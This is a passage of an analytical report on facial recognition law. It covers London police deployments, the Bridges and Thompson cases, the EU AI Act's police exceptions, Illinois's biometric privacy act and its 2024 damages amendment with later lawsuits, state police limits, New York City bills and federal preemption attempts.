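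Police use has grown quickly. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police deployed the cameras 203 times and scanned about 3.1 million faces, which led to 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,200 faces scanned. The force recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten is too few to measure bias precisely, and the figures also depend on which neighbourhoods the vans visit. The government paid for ten more vans for other forces in 2025 and plans to raise the national total to 50. The Metropolitan Police has also mounted cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London.

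The courts have changed how police use live facial recognition but have not stopped them from using it. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued after South Wales Police cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds. Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. But the judges did not require a new statute, so police wrote more detailed policies and kept using the cameras.

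A second challenge reached the High Court in January 2026. A camera near London Bridge had wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, and officers had questioned him. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police. The case did not halt the deployments, and that June SC Media UK's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* reported plans for more.

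The government now wants a statute and opened a consultation in December 2025. The Home Office told Parliament that it wanted to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale" while keeping public confidence. In its reply to the consultation, Big Brother Watch objected that the technology had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation (*Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026)).

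The plans that UK ministers published on November 4, 2026 are still general and not yet law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statute that would give police specific powers and obligations, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which would cover police in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The UK's biometrics commissioner supports the idea but says lawmakers must define the safeguards.

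Britain offers some support for the normalization thesis, because the government is proposing to authorize a practice that police have already made routine. Police and ministers came to rely on the technology without the public having to become more comfortable with it, and in London public support has recently fallen. By the time Parliament votes, forces will have bought the vans, trained the officers and collected years of arrests to cite. A prohibition like the EU's would now require them to give up an established practice, which the EU's mostly did not require of police on the continent.

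### Do exceptions protect a prohibition or hollow it out?

The EU's exceptions may have made its prohibition more durable. National governments pressed for police exceptions throughout the negotiations and would probably have rejected any prohibition without them. The exceptions also deprive opponents of their best examples. A minister seeking repeal can't argue that the rule stops police from finding a kidnapped child, because her own parliament can allow that search at any time. Madison's ban has exempted searches for missing children from the start, which gives it some of the same protection.

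The EU also controls the list of exceptions, so member states can't add to it themselves. A city council can add robbery to the exceptions in its own ban with one majority vote, but Italy's parliament couldn't add shoplifting to the EU's list even unanimously. When Italy's draft seemed to go too far, both its data protection authority and the European Commission objected.

Critics reply that an exception can change police practice far more than its wording suggests. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* quotes rights groups who claim that the exceptions for police weaken the protection against abuse. To find one missing child, a camera network must be able to scan everyone and must be in place before the child disappears. The Act forbids police to use live facial recognition but not to buy or install it, whereas San Francisco's ban also forbids departments to obtain it. An Italian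 city could therefore install a system in its main station this year, even if police might use it only twice. Once the cameras are up, each additional search costs almost nothing, and police will have a reason to ask for more searches.

Some of the wording could also be interpreted broadly. Any large concert or Christmas market might be said to face a "foreseeable" terrorist threat. If prosecutors accept that argument and renew their permission every 15 days, police could use live facial recognition in a city centre for months without any change to the law.

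The evidence so far slightly favours the exceptions' defenders. Police in the EU are not known to have used the exceptions to scan crowds routinely, while police in London alone scanned about three million faces in a year. This comparison does not prove that the Act made the difference, because several EU countries already had stricter data protection traditions than Britain, and their police had less experience with live facial recognition when the Act was passed. Hungary's case also suggests that a government that wants to act quickly may not use the exceptions if it can search recordings instead.

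Italy should provide better evidence soon. The Act requires national authorities to report to the Commission each year on live use, including the number and results of authorization decisions. If Italian prosecutors approve a handful of short searches for named people and refuse some others, the exceptions will be working as their defenders promised. If they approve nearly every request and keep renewing it for the same stations, passengers there will have their faces scanned every day despite the prohibition.

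## Are American state biometric laws holding?

State biometric laws are mostly holding. Illinois still requires companies to get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprint or faceprint, and people can sue companies that don't, although a 2024 amendment greatly reduced how much they can win. State limits on police use are looser than the city bans, but the only known rollbacks are Virginia's new conditions, Vermont's narrow exception and California's lapsed body camera law. Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times but has not done so.

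### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008, when companies were trying out finger scanners in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but not ordinary photographs. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It may not sell the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying them.

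Under Illinois's biometric law, a person can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly, plus legal fees. The state's courts don't require proof of any harm beyond the violation. Someone who wins a suit under San Francisco's ban recovers only legal costs.

Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it. The first suit came 13 years later, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. State enforcement can therefore be severe, but residents have to wait for an attorney general who wants to act. In Illinois, private plaintiffs had already won $650 million from Facebook by 2021.

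The act has large gaps. It exempts state and local agencies, contractors working for them, and many banks. An employer can also require workers to sign the release as a condition of employment, so a warehouse worker who refuses to give her fingerprint may have to find another job.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not bind the police, but it has limited what they can buy. In 2022 Clearview AI settled a suit that the ACLU had brought under the act. The company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide, and not to give Illinois police access to it for five years.

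### How each scan became a violation

White Castle, a restaurant chain, made its Illinois employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers. Latrina Cothron, a manager, sued because the company had not asked for her consent until 2018. White Castle replied that her claim arose with the first scan after the act took effect in 2008, so she had sued too late.

In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a new claim arises every time a company scans a fingerprint or sends it to an outside firm without consent. The majority reasoned that the system has to capture the print again each time to compare it with the stored copy. The three dissenters argued that the company gains nothing new from later scans, and that a person can lose control of the same fingerprint only once.

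White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, or nearly $1.8 million each. The court's majority noted that judges could award less and that nothing in the act suggested legislators wanted to destroy businesses. It asked the legislature to make its intentions clear.

Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one payment. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as consent.

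| Case | Counting every scan | One payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| White Castle, up to 9,500 workers | More than $17 billion, by its own estimate | $9.5 million if negligent, $47.5 million if reckless |
| Reginald Clay, a truck driver with about 1,500 scans | $7.5 million if reckless | $5,000 if reckless |

The last column assumes one payment for collecting the data. The amendment covers collection and disclosure in separate clauses, so a worker whose employer also sent her fingerprint to a contractor might claim a second payment. In *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, Maatman, Ryan and Zmick read the limit as $5,000 per person in total, but their firm defends companies in these cases.

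### What happens to older claims

The amendment did not mention pending lawsuits. Three federal trial judges decided that plaintiffs in those cases could still seek damages for every scan. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed all three. It reasoned that legislators had changed the remedy without changing companies' duties, and that under Illinois law a change of remedy applies to pending cases. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois' Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) put the possible difference for companies at millions or even billions of dollars.

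A federal court's reading of an Illinois statute is not final. Before the Seventh Circuit held that the BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively, several state courts had ruled that it does not, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that the state's appellate courts had not addressed the question when it was published, and no later appellate ruling is known.

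The decision may push some older claims into state court. Federal courts hear many individual disputes between people from different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. One of the three plaintiffs, John Gregg, fell below that amount once a judge limited him to a single payment (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*). A plaintiff like him could end up before a state judge who is free to count every scan.

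### Did the amendment weaken the law?

The amendment weakened the penalty. Experts expect the Seventh Circuit's ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Smaller settlements may lead lawyers to take fewer cases. The amendment also gives a company already breaking the law less reason to stop. An employer that has scanned 100 workers without consent owes those workers no more if it continues for another five years, though a court can order it to stop and each new employee it scans adds to what it owes.

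The duty to get consent did not change, and one payment per person is still a serious threat to a company with millions of customers. Apple's Photos app sorts pictures by the people in them, using a list of numbers it calculates from each face. According to Rijo (2026) in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, nobody disputes that Apple never got written consent for this from Illinois users. Apple argues that the numbers are not biometric data and that it doesn't possess them.

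On September 30 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She ruled that encryption does not stop Apple from controlling data that it copies to its servers. A trial would decide whether the numbers can identify a person, and whether Apple also controls the data that stay on people's phones. Before the judge removed one group of plaintiffs, Young (2026) put the possible cost at $32.5 billion in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people.

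Other suits have also survived the change in damages:

- In June 2026 a judge let a worker sue on behalf of his colleagues at Universal Intermodal, one of the companies that had won the April ruling (Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*).
- In July the Seventh Circuit revived a case about a tool for trying on glasses online (Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*).
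- By October a suit on behalf of potentially thousands of truck drivers was going ahead against Union Pacific, which had claimed the exemption for state contractors (Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*).

In August the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung by users of its phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. If other courts follow that reasoning, companies will have a good reason to keep faceprints on customers' own devices, where neither the company nor the police can search them in bulk.

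The amendment probably made the Illinois law easier to keep on the books. A ruling that exposed a restaurant chain to $17 billion in damages gave large employers in the state a reason to lobby against the right to sue. Legislators capped the damages instead of abolishing that right. The amendment also does not allow any collection that the act used to forbid, so it does not count as a carve-out.

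This history is hard to reconcile with the normalization thesis. Finger scanners and face unlocking have become ordinary since 2008, yet the consent rule remains. Widespread use did put pressure on the law, because the potential damages grew so large only after thousands of workers were scanning their fingers every day. But that pressure came from employers worried about cost, and there is no sign that the public had stopped wanting the law.

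### State limits on police

State laws mostly set conditions on police use of facial recognition instead of banning it. New Hampshire and Oregon, which are among the weakest in Laperruque's ranking for 2024, restrict it only on body cameras. The seven states in his strongest group combine several limits, and the table compares five of them.

| State and year | Searches of recorded images | Live facial recognition |
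|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2020 | Allowed, with public reports on each system | Needs a warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies |
| Maine, 2021 | Serious crimes only, through the FBI or the state motor vehicle bureau | Barred |
| Colorado, 2022 | Allowed, with public reports on each system | Continuous use in public needs a warrant |
| Montana, 2023 | Most need a warrant | Effectively ruled out by the warrant rule |
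| Maryland, 2024 | Listed serious crimes, without a warrant | Barred |

Suppose a detective has a clear picture of a man robbing a shop. In Washington or Colorado, she can run a facial recognition search herself. She can also do so in Maryland, because robbery is on the list of crimes for which the state allows it, but in Montana she needs a judge's approval first. In Maine, she has to send the picture to another agency because police there have no direct access to the software, according to *Maine bans facial recognition technology from schools and most police work*.

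Maine's arrangement is the easiest to check. The Maine Wire (2021) reported that the state police and the motor vehicle bureau must keep public records of the requests, and that people can sue if they believe an agency has broken the law. The Austin officers who had other agencies run searches for them left no such public record.

Maine, Washington, Colorado and Maryland also forbid police to arrest someone on a match alone. Witness identifications are the weak point of such a rule, and Detroit restricted them when it settled a wrongful arrest suit in 2024. An ACLU lawyer told the Royal Examiner that the city's officers can no longer go straight from a match to a witness identification.

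Companies that sell the technology have supported some of these laws. Microsoft backed Washington's law, which the ACLU of Maine criticizes in *Maine facial recognition law* for authorizing police use across the state. Maryland's law passed unanimously, according to Biometric Update's *Maryland bill on police use of facial recognition*, and the Security Industry Association, an industry group, praised it in *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Industry support should help a law last by removing one likely source of pressure for repeal, but it may also mean that the law restricts little that police want to do.

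Virginia and Vermont loosened their rules, but other states have tightened theirs. Utah limited searches to serious crimes in 2021 and later added a warrant rule, which ID Tech Wire says now covers most police use. Colorado, which already limited police use, added consent rules for companies in 2025. There are no reports that any of the five states in the table has loosened its main rules for police, but the latest comparisons date from 2025 and could miss a small or recent amendment.

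Maryland and Montana do not fit the normalization thesis well. Maryland legislators restricted police face searches after police had been running them for over a decade, and Montana adopted its warrant rule in 2023, after the wave of city bans had ended. It is much harder to say whether police obey these laws, because nobody seems to have published a count of how many face searches in Montana or Utah had a warrant.

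### New York City's proposals

New York City already requires businesses that collect customers' biometric data to post a sign. In January 2026, a Manhattan branch of the supermarket Wegmans posted signs telling customers that it would collect and store data on their faces, eyes and voices. One bill before the City Council would ban facial recognition in businesses open to the public, and another would ban it in residential buildings. Guerrero describes a newly redesigned 42-story tower that offers tenants entry by face scan.

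Shops defend the technology as a way to stop repeat shoplifters. The supermarket chain Fairway argued that theft raises prices for every customer. Shahana Hanif, the council member who introduced the business bill, objects that nobody knows where the data go.

A ban would protect shoppers more than a sign does, because a sign leaves them only the choice of shopping elsewhere. In a shop, Illinois's consent rule can have nearly the same effect as a ban. To check everyone at the door against a list of suspected thieves, the shop would need a signed release from each person before the camera scanned them, and the thieves would be unlikely to sign. Consent protects tenants less, because a landlord can ask for it when someone badly needs a flat.

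The business bill has 26 endorsements, just enough to pass it but eight short of the two-thirds needed to override a mayor's veto. Neither bill had come to a vote by August. On November 13 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a local privacy group, welcomed the council's ban on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set prices. The group was still calling for a ban on facial recognition in businesses. The council is therefore willing to restrict what companies do with personal data, but it has yet to vote on face scans.

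### Could a state override a city's ban?

A state could usually override a city's facial recognition ban, because American cities get their powers from their states. No state is known to have done so. A state law that sets conditions on police use does not normally force a city to use the technology, and King County passed its ban a year after Washington State passed its law.

City bans on private use are more vulnerable to state law than bans on government use. A 2023 Texas law stops cities from regulating many matters that the state's business code covers, and that code includes the Texas biometric law. If Austin copied Portland, Oregon, and banned facial recognition in shops, a business could argue that the city had no power to do so. That argument would be much weaker against Austin's existing ban, which governs the city's own staff.

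### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override state and local biometric laws, and how many it overrides would depend on the wording of the bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state and local regulation of AI systems and automated decision systems. That wording could have covered many laws on facial recognition, which relies on AI to classify and match faces. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

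President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. He also called for a national law to replace state rules, except those on states' own use of AI. Limits on state and local police fit most naturally within that exception.

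The bills of 2026 vary in reach. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override certain state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It is aimed at state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A warrant rule restricts how police use a finished product, and the Illinois act restricts data collection, so neither obviously fits that description.

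Training is the most likely source of conflict. A company that trained a facial recognition model on the faces of Illinois residents could claim that the consent rule interferes with developing AI. Illinois could answer that the rule predates the modern AI industry and applies equally to fingerprint clocks and neural networks. The question may never reach a court, since House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

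A Senate draft from September may go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block dangerous models. Whether it would override facial recognition laws would depend on how the final text defines an AI law. Neither draft is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

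Even a broad federal law might not override state limits on police. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that Missouri could bar its own cities from offering telephone service, despite a federal law that stopped states from barring "any entity" from doing so, because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered a state's own cities. A state could use the same reasoning to defend limits on its own police. The reasoning would not protect Illinois's consent rule or a possible New York City ban on face scans in shops, because both would govern private businesses.
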